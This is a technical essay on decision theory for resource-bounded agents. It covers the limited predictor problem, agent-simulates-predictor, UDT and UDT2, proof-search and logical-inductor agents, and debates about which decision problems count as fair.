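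The two approaches also treat ignorance of running times differently. A machine's running time on a given input is a mathematical fact, so a perfect reasoner would never be unsure of it. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) allows "impossible" states, in which a composite number counts as prime or a machine halts at a step where it doesn't actually halt. The decision maker assigns probabilities to these states. Slepnev's agent uses no probabilities and instead proves what would follow if its running time were below g(L), which its programmer has made sure is the case. Probabilities make the theory applicable to agents that can't prove anything useful about a program. But the 2011 paper acknowledges that estimating them, such as the chance that a machine halts within 10,000 steps, itself takes computation, which the framework doesn't count.

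The framework does assign a value to help with a search. In another example, a safe contains a secret worth $1,000,000, and its combination has 40 binary digits. A decision maker who can try only 2^20 combinations has a one in 2^20 chance of opening it, so the attempt is worth about 95 cents. Learning the first 20 digits raises that value to the full million, although those digits reveal nothing about the secret. An LPP agent that has to guess the digits of N is in a similar position. Giving it the intended proof would add nothing that doesn't already follow from the source of U, but checking the proof could take a tiny fraction of N, while finding it takes far more.

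Halpern and colleagues contrast reducing an agent's payoff for computing more with limiting how much it can compute. They model the limited agent as a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. They describe a series of simple automata for an agent that receives noisy signals about a changing world and must decide repeatedly. With enough states, such an automaton gets arbitrarily close to the best possible average payoff, provided the world changes rarely enough. This resembles the guarantee Slepnev originally wanted, success for every sufficiently large N, but Halpern and colleagues design a different automaton for each size and analyse the problem themselves instead of leaving that to the automaton.

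In Halpern and Pass's *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014), a player chooses a machine in advance, and the machine's internal state represents what it knows at each point as it computes during the game. Which situations a player can tell apart therefore depends on the machine it has chosen, whereas in standard game theory the rules of the game determine this. The LPP agent's knowledge depends on its program in the same way. After N steps, an agent whose proof is short enough to find in that time knows its payoffs, while one that is still searching does not, even though both started with the same source code for U.

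## Agents that decide before they can work out the prediction

In the LPP, an exhaustive search fails because the agent runs out of time. Slepnev compared the LPP with an older problem, agent simulates predictor (ASP), in which the agent has plenty of time. The agent uses it to work out what the predictor has done, treats the prediction as settled, and loses by taking both boxes.

### A predictor that reasons about the agent

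Gary Drescher proposed ASP in April 2010, distilling it from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Wei Dai and others had already discussed. The predictor reasons from general knowledge of the agent's decision theory and computing power, without running the agent. The agent follows UDT and can simulate the predictor in full.

After simulating the predictor, the agent knows what is in the second box. It no longer treats the prediction as depending on its own calculation, so two-boxing looks $1,000 better whatever the box holds. The predictor can predict this reasoning, so it leaves the second box empty, as the simulation showed, and the agent gets $1,000. A simpler agent that always one-boxes would have received $1 million.

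In 2011 Slepnev turned this into a problem about proofs. The agent searches all proofs up to some great length and takes the action with the highest proved payoff. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, but only among much shorter proofs, of up to k symbols. It also has an extra axiom, which states that the agent's formal system is consistent. It can then argue as follows:

1. The agent has enough time to simulate the predictor, so it will find a proof that the second box holds X dollars, where X is either 0 or 1,000,000.
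2. It will therefore also find proofs that one-boxing pays X and two-boxing pays X + 1,000.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest proved payoff. To one-box, it would need a proof that one-boxing pays at least X + 1,000.
4. Together with step 2, such a proof would show that the agent doesn't one-box. But if it did one-box, a record of its run would prove that too, and its formal system would be inconsistent.
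5. By the extra axiom, the system is consistent, so the agent two-boxes.

This argument never needs the value of X, so it is short enough for the predictor to find. The box stays empty.

Readers pointed out that the problem didn't specify what happens if the predictor finds no proof either way. If two-boxing is the default, as in the LPP, ASP differs from the LPP only in how U calculates the prediction:

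```
    # Predict one-boxing only if a short proof shows it.
    prediction = 1 if provable("A() == 1", k) else 2
```

### How a proof differs from a simulation

The LPP's prediction depends only on the agent's action and running time. In ASP, it depends on whether a short proof shows what the agent will do, so ASP's predictor can predict an agent that runs far longer than it does, as long as the agent's code is easy to reason about.

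The comparison below, which isn't from the posts, uses a million-step simulation for the LPP and proofs of up to a million symbols for ASP.

| Agent | LPP | ASP |
|---|---|---|
| `return 1` | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Counts to 10^100, then one-boxes | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Calculates for 900,000 steps, then one-boxes, with no proof shorter than a full record of the run | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Simulates the predictor, then two-boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

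The counting agent is too slow for the LPP, but a short proof by induction shows that its loop ends and that it then returns 1. The agent in the third row finishes in time for the LPP, but in ASP a record of its run takes more than a million symbols, so the predictor doesn't reach it and assumes two-boxing.

Calculating the prediction also has a different effect in the two problems. An LPP agent that simulates the predictor has to simulate its own first N steps, which takes it past step N. By then the prediction is two-boxing, so the agent is right to take both boxes. In ASP, an agent that calculates the prediction could ignore it and one-box, and it would get the million if the predictor could prove that it would do this.

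Wei Dai described what is effectively the LPP on the same mailing list in April 2010, two years before Slepnev's post. He later reposted the message in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. The predictor, called Omega, stops its simulation after 10^100 steps, and the agent has 10^200. In a companion problem, Omega uses 10^100 steps to predict which of a million boxes the agent will choose, then puts $1 million in each of the other boxes. The agent has 10^50 more steps than Omega but does not have Omega's source code. The agent benefits from being easy to predict in the first problem but hard to predict in the second.

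UDT fails in both the cut-off simulation and Drescher's ASP, and seems to think for too long in each, but Wei Dai suspected that this similarity might be superficial. The counting agent supports his suspicion, because it takes longer than either predictor and still wins in ASP.

### Two cases with stronger and weaker axioms

Slepnev's agent has more computing power than the predictor, but the predictor has stronger axioms. A forum writer, orthonormal, worked out the reverse case, in which the predictor has more computing power and the agent has stronger axioms. The weaker system is Peano arithmetic (PA), and the stronger one is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that PA is sound.

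Both cases use the following lemma. Let A be a program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose that ZFC has a short proof that A stops within some number of steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof of "A()=1 if and only if PA proves A()=1". Since ZFC proves that PA is sound, anything PA proves about A's action is true. Conversely, if A returns 1, a complete record of its run is a proof in PA. The record may be enormous, but the short ZFC proof only needs to show that it exists.

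In the first case, the agent searches ZFC proofs of up to k symbols, and the predictor goes through the proofs in PA until it finds one that settles the agent's action. The agent looks for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then for one that pays $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. For large enough k, it one-boxes:

1. By the lemma, ZFC has a short proof that the predictor fills the second box exactly when the agent one-boxes. So it also has short proofs that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and that two-boxing pays $1,000.
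2. Suppose the agent found a proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. It would two-box. But this proof and the one in step 1 together imply that it doesn't two-box, while the record of its run proves that it does. ZFC would be inconsistent.
3. The same argument excludes a proof that one-boxing pays $1,001,000 or that two-boxing pays $1,000,000. So if ZFC is consistent, the first proof the agent finds is that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, and it one-boxes.
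4. The agent's run is finite, so PA proves that it one-boxes. The predictor finds this proof and fills the box.

In the second case, the predictor searches ZFC proofs of up to k symbols and the agent searches PA proofs, with the same list of payoffs. As stated, the agent's search is unlimited and would never end if no proof existed, so it is best to give it a limit far above k. The lemma now applies to the predictor, since the agent can prove the prediction by recording the predictor's run.

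1. Suppose the predictor predicts one-boxing. Then PA proves this, and so proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. It doesn't prove that one-boxing pays that much, so the agent two-boxes.
2. Suppose the predictor predicts two-boxing. Then PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,000. It proves no higher payoff for either action, so the agent reaches $1,000 on its list and two-boxes.
3. The agent two-boxes in both cases. The argument has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor finds it and leaves the second box empty.

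One reader objected that two-boxing may be correct here, because the agent's system can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so as far as the agent can prove, the predictor might be wrong. The reader still found the result worrying, because the agent's system proves that one-boxing pays $0 and doesn't prove that it pays $1,000,000. If the system merely lacked information about the predictor's accuracy, one might expect it to prove neither statement, or to prove both because the agent doesn't one-box.

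Giving each side an axiom that the other's system is consistent doesn't fix this. Another reader noted that both systems would then be inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The agent's system could prove that if it were inconsistent, the predictor's system could prove so by checking the contradiction. The predictor's system would then be inconsistent too, because it has an axiom that the agent's system is consistent. But the agent's system has an axiom that the predictor's system is consistent, so it could prove its own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can do.

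The result doesn't depend on limits on proof length. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* repeats the two cases with oracles instead of searches. In the first, the agent has a halting oracle for ZFC. The predictor has a more powerful oracle for PA extended with every true statement of the form "for all numbers n, …" whose instances a program can check. With these added statements, the predictor's system can prove what an oracle-using agent does, so the earlier proofs still work.

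The agent that succeeds in the first case would still fail in the LPP for a random N. It checks all ZFC strings up to k symbols, and the PA predictor waits until it finishes. The LPP predictor stops after N steps, and even with stronger axioms the agent would still have to guess the digits of N.

### Choosing a program and a time

A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post asked what the agent would do if it proved that acting on any proof above a certain length leads to only $1,000. The agent could prove this, but its decision procedure couldn't then ignore the longer proofs. The reader suggested letting proofs use their own length as a premise, so that the agent would prefer a short proof worth $1,000,000. Slepnev wanted a theory that would do this automatically, and said that his formalisation didn't. His later LPP agent, which includes a condition on running time, resembles this suggestion.

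In January 2011 Wei Dai had proposed a broader change, which he called UDT2. He introduced it with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which player A has 10^100 steps to decide and player B has 3^^^3. While B works out the consequences of cooperating or defecting, it is likely to simulate A, learn A's move, and then defect. The simulation is part of B's search for proofs, even though B doesn't set out to simulate A.

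Wei Dai thought that player A should turn itself into a program, K, that simulates the original two players and cooperates only if both of them turn into K within a time limit. Player B could then prove that A will defect unless B also becomes K in time. This would give B a reason to become K, even if B had already simulated A's decision.

UDT2 generalises this by having the agent choose a program to become, and when to become it, instead of an action. UDT's mathematical intuition module, still unspecified, keeps refining its estimates of what follows from what. At regular intervals the agent interrupts the module, gets its current estimate of the utility of becoming each possible program at that moment, and runs the program with the highest estimate. One of these programs lets the module run for another period and then repeats the choice, so the agent also decides whether more thinking is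 worthwhile.

In the LPP with N = 1,000,000, an agent that interrupts the module after 1,000 steps could become `return 1` and win. In ASP, it could do the same before simulating the predictor. Wei Dai believed that UDT2 solves ASP and both of his own Newcomb variants, but he left out the details and gave no proof. When he reposted the idea, he wrote that he wasn't very happy with it.

For a random N, the agent wins if the module can read N from U and reach sensible estimates before step N. If the module is an exhaustive proof search, it will not have found a proof about U by step N, so the agent has no basis for preferring `return 1` to `return 2`.

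*Identity and quining in UDT* describes the thinking time more precisely. The agent has a fixed total time, spends part of it choosing a program, and runs that program for the rest. When it compares programs, it evaluates each as if the program first did nothing for as long as the choice takes. In the LPP, this evaluation would take into account that every one-boxing program is worthless if the choice takes more than N steps. But someone still has to decide how long the choice should take, and the agent ignores its input until it has finished choosing.

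An agent can also exploit its opponent by deciding first. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a game from Soares and Fallenstein in which two players each write down a number and receive that many dollars, as long as the total isn't too large (a 9 and a 1 are acceptable, but two 6s are not). A human who knows only that UDT is a powerful predictor writes 9. UDT foresees this and writes 1, so the better predictor gets $1 and the human gets $9. A UDT2 agent might avoid this by settling on 9 before it predicts the human, but if the human has also settled on 9, neither gets anything.

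### Keeping the prediction unpredictable

In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012), Vladimir Nesov tried to stop the agent from learning the prediction too early. His method extends the chicken rule, which keeps an agent from proving what it won't do. In the basic move, which he calls a *diagonal step*, the agent checks whether somebody can predict it and, if so, acts against the prediction.

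In Nesov's version of ASP, the predictor looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes, and predicts two-boxing if it finds none. The agent runs its own proof search for M steps. If the search shows that the predictor predicts one-boxing, the agent two-boxes, which means the predictor has proved a false statement. So if both systems are sound, the agent can't find out within M steps that the second box is full.

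Nesov wants the agent to be unable to work out the prediction outright, but able to work it out given its own action. The agent might still prove, for example, that the box is full if it one-boxes, and could then compare its actions before it knows what is in the box. Slepnev asked why the predictor wouldn't foresee two-boxing, since the agent threatens to two-box if it discovers a favourable prediction. Nesov replied that the agent isn't supposed to discover the prediction, so the threat shouldn't take effect.

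Wei Dai objected that a record of the predictor's run proves the prediction, and an agent that searches all proofs up to a sufficient length must find that record. Nesov answered that the agent decides before its search reaches the record. M is tiny compared with the number of steps the agent could use. The agent has to find the conditional proof first, and the predictor must then be able to prove that the agent one-boxes, using its own limited resources.

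Nobody has shown that both proofs exist. Nesov listed a formal analysis of ASP and a proof that both sides one-box as open problems. Wei Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world it should keep unpredictable. Nesov had no complete algorithm, but suggested that it might be good to keep all kinds of facts unpredictable, as long as they remain predictable given the agent's action.

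This wouldn't solve the LPP for a random N either. When the LPP's simulation finishes, the prediction is the agent's own action, so keeping the prediction unpredictable adds little to the chicken rule. The agent must also choose M so that its search covers the intended proof. If that proof contains a random N, the search is too slow, and the diagonal step makes the agent slower still.

### Tasks that require simulating the predictor

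An early decision works well as long as the agent doesn't need the simulation for anything else. One algorithm proposed for ASP uses a "logical uncertainty engine", which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements the agent hasn't proved. The algorithm has difficulty when the agent must output the result of simulating the predictor to get the payoff.

Suppose the agent must give both a choice of boxes and a copy of the predictor's calculation, and it gets nothing if the copy is wrong. If it decides on the whole answer early, the copy will probably be wrong. If it simulates the predictor first, it knows the prediction when it chooses the boxes, and the old argument for two-boxing applies again.

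The algorithm's designer thought that the agent could divide its output into parts and consider each one separately. The agent would have to find this division while the predictor could still follow the calculation, and it would need a rule of thumb for which divisions to examine and how much time to give each. It could then choose one-boxing early and fill in the copy later. The agent may also have to prove in advance that its later self will produce the correct copy. It would be easier to prove things about a separate subroutine that only simulates the predictor.

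The designer had no good answer for a task in which the agent needs the simulation's result to express its choice. For example, it might need the result to decode which of two numbers stands for one-boxing. It then can't separate its choice of boxes from the simulation, because it can't tell which number to write down without the result. One possible answer, which wasn't part of that exchange, is to choose a program instead of a number, as UDT2 does. The program would simulate the predictor, decode the two numbers, and return the one for one-boxing whatever the prediction was. The predictor would have to prove that the agent adopts this program and doesn't reconsider after seeing the result.

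The algorithm has a weakness even without such tasks. If the predictor has stronger axioms, the agent may regard its own two-boxing as evidence that those axioms are inconsistent. It could then expect that if it two-boxes, the predictor will have wrongly predicted one-boxing and filled the box. The designer had no proof that the agent one-boxes in this case, and thought it would behave reasonably only if it didn't trust itself too much. Limiting its self-trust would badly hurt the agent in problems with several decisions in a row, where it has to rely on its later choices. This analysis also doesn't establish how quickly the engine forms useful estimates, so the LPP for a random N remains unsolved.

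### Choosing a policy from early beliefs

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Abram Demski (2017) replaced the unspecified module with a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that runs a market in which simple programs trade on whether mathematical statements are true. The prices serve as the statements' probabilities, and they become harder to exploit as the market runs. Let P_n be the prices at stage n.

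The agent uses the market twice:

1. Run the market to an early stage f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n. Demski's example is f(n) = log n.
2. Use the early prices to estimate the utility of each *policy*, a program that takes the later prices P_n and returns an action. Select the policy with the highest estimate.
3. Run the market to stage n, give P_n to the policy, and take the action it returns.

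Occasionally the agent explores by selecting a policy at random, so that the market has evidence about policies the agent would otherwise avoid.

In this version of ASP, the predictor runs the market to stage g(n), which comes before n, so the agent's later prices reveal the prediction. But if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can work out which policy the agent selects and respond to it. At stage f(n), the agent doesn't know the prediction and can see that one-boxing policies are associated with a full box, so it selects a policy that one-boxes even after P_n has revealed the box's contents.

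The best policy depends on how the predictor responds. If it fills the opaque box with an amount proportional to the probability of one-boxing, the agent should always one-box. If it puts in the full million whenever that probability is at least 95%, the agent can one-box slightly more than 95% of the time. With Newcomb's payoffs, a policy that one-boxes 96% of the time would get the million and an average of $40 more from the other box.

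Demski argues that the agent converges to the right policy as n grows, but he calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on the choice of f. If f(n) is too small, the early prices are unreliable, and if it is too large, the agent already knows the prediction when it selects a policy. Richard Ngo suggested using an earlier stage, f(f(n)), to decide how to use stage f(n). Martín Soto answered that extra levels don't remove the conflict. The agent still makes its first choice at the earliest stage, and an amount of information that is too little for one problem may be too much for another.

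In a problem called Troll Bridge, the method fails for every f that keeps growing. The agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge, but if it crosses while exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose that at the early stage the market has a proof that crossing yields 0. The best policy is then not to cross, so an agent that crosses must be exploring, and crossing does yield 0. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, and the agent won't cross once the early stage is late enough to include it. Demski hadn't checked the details of the argument. Paul Christiano doubted it and proposed testing it on a market in which one trader holds 90% of the initial money and favors crossing. Demski expected the trader to lose its money as soon as the proof appeared, but agreed that the case needed checking.

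Christiano also thought the method seemed very close to UDT2. Demski replied that he could define his method precisely, and that f controls how much the agent learns before it commits itself. He didn't expect the method to solve any problem that UDT2 wouldn't. The method also locks the agent into the policy it selects. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* notes that such a policy may be clever enough to examine and copy better policies, but nothing guarantees this.

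For the LPP, this method has an advantage over the other proposals. Because the number n may be too long to appear in any statement on the early market, the agent estimates the payoff of U(x) for an unknown x with f(x) = f(n), rather than the payoff of U(n) in particular. The policy then handles the actual n. An agent that used this method on a numbered series of LPPs wouldn't have to guess the digits of N.

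Demski doesn't discuss the LPP, so this is only a sketch. Let n be the time limit N, and suppose that reaching stage m takes 2^(2^m) steps. With f(N) = log log N − 1, the agent reaches the early stage after about √N steps. If the early prices favour a policy that reads which number stands for one-boxing and returns it, the agent can finish long before step N, whether or not N is random. This requires changing Demski's design so that the agent runs the market to stage N only if its policy needs the later prices.

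Under the same assumption, however, N must be about 2^(2^101) for the market to reach even stage 100 in time, and nobody knows which stage would be enough. The agent also has to receive the problems as a series, while Slepnev's agent gets the source of a single world program. And because the agent sometimes explores, it could select a two-boxing policy at some large N, so there might be no bound above which it always wins.

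### Recent work on updateless agents

LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page lists eight posts about the problem, none of them from 2025 or 2026. Newer work on updateless agents is mostly about whether such an agent would want to change its own decision procedure. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove results of this kind for UDT 1.0, which chooses the best action for each observation separately, and UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy, with an action for every possible observation, at once.

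A two-button example shows why the difference matters. An agent chooses between a green and a red button, forgets its choice, learns that this is its second turn, and chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and chooses green both times. UDT 1.0 makes each choice based on what it expects to choose on the other turn. If it expects red with probability q, then red is worth 5q dollars and green is worth 10(1 − q) dollars, so it chooses red whenever q is above 2/3.

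Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself if two policies with the same outward behaviour always have the same expected utility. Any self-modifying policy then has an equally good counterpart that takes the same actions without modifying itself. The LPP violates this assumption if outward behaviour means only the action. An agent that turns itself into `return 1` in time takes the same action as one that one-boxes too late, but only the first gets the million. UDT2 relies on this kind of gain.

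The paper gives no method for an agent whose thinking time counts against it. It does call UDT 1.1 unrealistic, because nobody can build a powerful agent by choosing its response to every situation in one big computation. A realistic agent has to do new work in new situations, and its earlier self can't predict exactly what that work will produce. UDT 1.0 is more promising in this respect, but the corresponding theorem needs a further assumption that excludes traps like the one with the buttons. According to Demski and colleagues, the agent in that proof trusts its later choices because the theorem assumes it believes they are good, not because of anything in its decision procedure.

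## Which failures count against the agent

No agent wins every problem, because for any agent, someone can write a world program that pays it less than other agents. A failure therefore counts against an agent only if the problem is a reasonable test. Decision theorists call such problems *fair*, and they disagree about which problems qualify.

### Problems that depend only on the action

Under the simplest definition, a problem is fair if the payoff depends only on what the agent does in it, not on how the agent reaches its choice or what it would do in other problems. These are the decision-determined problems that UDT was designed for. In terms of programs, U must return the same number for any two agents that return the same action.

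The ordinary Newcomb program passes this test, although some people call Newcomb's problem unfair because the predictor examines the player's reasoning. That reasoning affects the boxes only through the action it leads to, so every one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and every two-boxer gets $1,000.

The LPP fails the test, because a one-boxer that runs past step N gets nothing.

A wider definition of fairness could count running time as part of what an agent does. The LPP and all LPP-like problems would then be fair. ASP would still be unfair, because two agents can one-box after the same number of steps even though there is a short proof of what the agent will do for only one of them.

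Slepnev later described three classes of fair problems for UDT: single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in a logic of provability. He considered the three basically equivalent. He had found no such class for programs without oracles, and ASP didn't seem fair to him in spirit.

### Worlds that reward a method

Suppose an agent can take an apple or a banana, and the world pays $1,000 for taking the apple. This problem is fair. It would be unfair if the world paid only agents whose reason for taking the apple was that "apple" comes first alphabetically. An agent that took the apple after comparing the payoffs would then get nothing for the same action.

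A reader of *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 forum post, described a harsher version. An agent that always takes the alphabetically first option gets $1,000, and any other agent gets a year of torture. The alphabetical agent does best here, but that is no reason to choose alphabetically, because one can write a similar problem to favour any method.

The LPP is less arbitrary. Its predictor checks whether the agent finishes in time, and an agent can meet a deadline by many methods.

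According to another reader, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a fair test lets the payoff depend on what an agent does and what it is predicted to do, but not on what it is. Taken literally, this counts the LPP as fair, because the action and the prediction determine the payoff. But it also allows a predictor that assumes every UDT agent will two-box without examining the agent, so the test needs a further condition on how the predictor reaches its predictions.

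### The anti-Newcomb problem

*Problematic Problems for TDT* is mainly about problems that look fair but put one theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), at a disadvantage. Yudkowsky proposed TDT, which also one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. In one variant of that problem, the predictor simulates a TDT agent facing the same problem, whoever the actual player is, and fills the second box if the simulated agent one-boxes.

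A TDT agent can prove that the simulated TDT agent will make the same choice, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. Any other agent can work out that the simulated agent one-boxed, take both boxes, and get $1,001,000. The version with a simulated UDT agent is called the *anti-Newcomb problem*.

This problem is fair by the simple definition, because once U is written, the simulated agent's answer is a fixed number and the payoff depends only on the player's action. But when the simulated agent is the player, it can't get the larger amount, because its own two-boxing would empty the second box.

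A small change makes the loss total. In the program below, `target` is a complete agent program that somebody has copied into U, and the player has to pick one of two boxes:

```
def U():
    # Put the money in the box that the target doesn't pick.
    full_box = 2 if target() == 1 else 1
    # Pay the player if it picks that box.
    return 1000000 if A() == full_box else 0
```

The money is in whichever box the target doesn't pick, so the target always gets nothing when it is also the player. One of the two programs `return 1` and `return 2` gets the million. The same construction works against any deterministic agent that gives an answer, so for every such agent there is a problem on which a one-line program does better. This is a *diagonal construction*, like Nesov's diagonal step, except that here the world acts against a prediction of the agent.

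An agent with a source of random numbers that the predictor can't see could pick each box half the time and get the money in half of all cases. *Problematic Problems for TDT* weakens this defence by using ten boxes. The predictor works out how likely a TDT agent is to pick each box and puts $1,000,000 in the least likely one, choosing the lowest number if there is a tie. The TDT agent can do no better than pick all ten with equal probability, which gives it a 10% chance of the money. Any other agent can follow this reasoning and pick box 1. Adding more boxes makes the TDT agent's chance as small as the designer likes.

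Readers also considered whether an agent could escape by adding a comment to its source code. Suppose two programs, Alice and Bob, differ only in a comment that gives their name, and the predictor simulates Alice. When Alice plays, she sees that the simulated program is identical to her own and one-boxes. Bob sees that the simulated program differs from his own, works out that it one-boxes, and takes both boxes. But if Alice and Bob play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, they can still cooperate, because their positions are symmetric and each sees an opponent that differs only by a comment.

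This escape only moves the problem to Bob, since somebody can write another world that simulates him. It also fails in Slepnev's variant, where the predictor's copy of the agent contains comments. Quining gives the agent and its copy the same text, without the comments, so neither can find the difference and both return the same action.

### The best result for this agent

One could judge an agent by what it could have achieved itself and ignore what other agents would get. A reader of the 2012 post illustrated the difference with a coin toss. On heads, the predictor simulates an agent that two-boxes because it follows *causal decision theory*, which considers only what an action causes. On tails, it simulates a TDT agent. The second box is full only if the simulated agent one-boxed.

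A TDT player gets $0 after heads and $1,000,000 after tails, for an average of $500,000. A causal player gets $1,000 or $1,001,000, for an average of $501,000. The TDT player earns less even though the predictor treats the two theories alike. One-boxing is still the best it can do, because if it switched to two-boxing, the simulated TDT agent would too, and the player would get only $1,000.

This standard excuses losses to the diagonal construction, but it can also excuse losses that should count against the agent, because it takes the agent's program as given, while the LPP tests which program to write.

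### Asymptotic decision theory

*Asymptotic decision theory* applies to a long series of problems and estimates payoffs with a logical inductor. The original paper called a problem fair if all agents that take the same action get the same result. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* explains why its author gave up that definition.

The agent starts with a finite list of descriptions of its world, each of which gives the payoff for any strategy. It discards descriptions that wrongly predict the agent's own payoffs. It then selects the remaining description with the highest possible payoff and plays the strategy that achieves that payoff under that description.

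This agent one-boxes in ASP. The correct description shows that always one-boxing earns more than always two-boxing, so the agent learns to copy the one-boxing strategy. An earlier type of agent that relied on occasional random exploration learned to two-box. The weak predictor couldn't foresee the exploration, so two-boxing always seemed to pay more.

The original paper also claimed that the agent does at least as well as every strategy on its list. A diagonal problem refutes this. In it, a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent not to take, and one of the boxes is shiny, which makes the box itself worth $10. The agent can calculate afterwards that always taking the same box, shiny or not, would have earned about $500 a round. But it actually takes the shiny box about half the time, always misses the $1,000, and averages about $5 a round.

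*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* therefore proposes calling a problem *regret-free* if the agent does at least as well by optimising for that problem as by optimising for any other. The shiny-box problem isn't regret-free, because an agent that wrongly believed it was in a world that only rewards the plain box would take that box every time and average about $500 a round. The predictor would still be acting against the agent that optimises for the real problem. If the predictor instead acts against whichever agent is playing, no agent can do better than the $10, so the problem is regret-free.

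The new definition also has a gap, because it protects only the optimising agent. A problem can be regret-free and still single out some other theory. One could define regret relative to the agent being judged, but then ordinary games could count as unfair to simple agents. The writeup also left open the conjecture that the agent does well whenever all the worlds on its list are regret-free.

### Kosoy and Demski on weak predictors

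None of this settles what an agent should do against a predictor weaker than itself. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, discussed that question with Abram Demski in the comments on Lukas Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019).

Kosoy started from the idea that decision-making can't be separated from learning. In Newcomb's problem, the player is told that the predictor is accurate, but a realistic agent has to learn this, usually from repeated encounters. An agent that learns from its rewards will discover that the second box is full when it one-boxes, so it will come to one-box without any theory about predictors.

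Demski asked what would happen if the predictor were much slower than the agent, and Kosoy answered that it depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent can model it completely and finds out that one-boxing for long enough fills the box. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code, the agent learns to two-box.

She had never been convinced that the version with source code was fair. She had once half-joked about a "predictor" consisting of the line `return DEFECT` and a comment that it defects only because it knows its opponent will. That program comes with the same claim as a weak predictor but predicts nothing, and it is unclear how weak a predictor can get before an agent should ignore it. Demski agreed that some predictors are too weak to matter, and was willing to drop the purely logical version of ASP as a requirement.

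He still thought learning alone was not enough. If the encounters are far apart, an agent that cares little about the future may two-box every time, even though it would prefer to be known as a one-boxer. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem always expects the agent to repeat its previous choice. One-boxing then costs $1,000 now and brings $1,000,000 in the next round, so two-boxing is better only for an agent that values a dollar in the next round at less than a tenth of a cent today.

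Kosoy replied that such an agent should two-box, because it prefers the immediate gain and would get less, by its own standards, if it one-boxed in some rounds. Demski accepted this for a predictor whose first guess is fixed or random, but not for one that has the agent's source code and time to think before the first round. Against that predictor, a one-boxing agent would get more even in the first round, so impatience no longer justifies two-boxing. The two-boxer can imagine the one-boxing strategy and regret not having followed it. Demski wanted a definition of regret that would let an agent learn from this.

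He added that future rewards can't motivate an agent in its last encounter with a predictor. If the agent therefore two-boxes in that encounter and knows in advance that it will be the last, the same reasoning can then apply to earlier encounters.

Kosoy doubted that the predictor could be both much weaker than the agent and accurate from the start, since a stronger agent could work out the prediction and do the opposite. The agent would also have to learn that the predictor was reliable. If it learned this by meeting many predictors in turn, it would again learn that one-boxing gives the higher payoff. Demski answered that the agent could make itself unpredictable but had no reason to. It could instead decide early, while the predictor could still follow its reasoning, and keep thinking about other matters. It could spend the first part of its time practising on smaller problems to learn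 when deciding early helps.

Kosoy found this "sort of reasonable" and described a model of it based on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the predictor simulates the agent, and succeeds if the agent runs no program that takes too much computation for the predictor. Otherwise, the predictor may default to defection. The agent can learn that if it avoids such programs and cooperates, the predictor cooperates too. If no other behavior gives a higher reward, the agent learns to cooperate. This is close to a repeated LPP.

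Vladimir Nesov leaned towards Kosoy's view of ASP. He also thought that a predictor that schemes against an agent's attempts to manipulate it has become another agent. It may be better for a predictor to give up, as it does in ASP. The LPP's predictor also gives up when it stops after N steps.

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy presented infra-Bayesianism, a framework she developed with Alex Appel for agents whose world may be more complex than any hypothesis they can consider and may contain predictors that simulate them. In later comments, she leaned towards not expecting an agent to succeed when its payoff depends on a situation that never occurs. For example, a perfect predictor might fill a transparent box only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full. An agent that would two-box never sees a full box, so it can't learn what it would gain by one-boxing. Kosoy then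 corrected herself, saying that under one version of her theory the agent would one-box if the problem were repeated.

Demski continued to defend updateless agents, but also asked how long they should rely on old beliefs. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* begins with a predictor that asks the agent for money after a coin toss. The predictor would have rewarded the agent if the coin had landed the other way and the agent was the sort that pays. The agent pays, and a week later the predictor makes the same request about the same toss. The agent's original beliefs still give each side of the coin a probability of one half, so they support paying again. An agent that commits early enough to win the LPP could likewise keep a commitment that no longer makes sense.

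### The verdict on a random time limit

These writers didn't apply their rules to an exhaustive search in the LPP with a random N, so the verdicts below are inferences.

| Rule | Does the failure count? |
|---|---|
| The payoff may depend only on the action | No |
| The payoff may depend on the action and the running time | Yes |
| The agent must get the best result it can get itself | Only if it one-boxes too late |
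| Kosoy: the agent must learn from experience | Not in a single encounter, but yes if it keeps failing in repeated ones |
| Demski: the agent must not regret its way of deciding | Yes, if it had time to learn to decide early |
| The problem must be regret-free | No, if N is large enough |

Under the simple definition, the failure doesn't count against the agent. But the definition excludes the whole LPP, so Slepnev's success with time limits such as 3^^^3 wouldn't count for his agent either.

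For Kosoy, much depends on whether the problem is repeated. In a single LPP, the predictor runs the agent's code and has no past choices to learn from, which resembles the case she doubted. If the problem repeats with the same N, the agent can try one-boxing quickly and see that the box is full. It then knows a safe running time without having proved anything about N, so the random digits don't stop it. An agent that starts the same exhaustive search in every round ignores this evidence.

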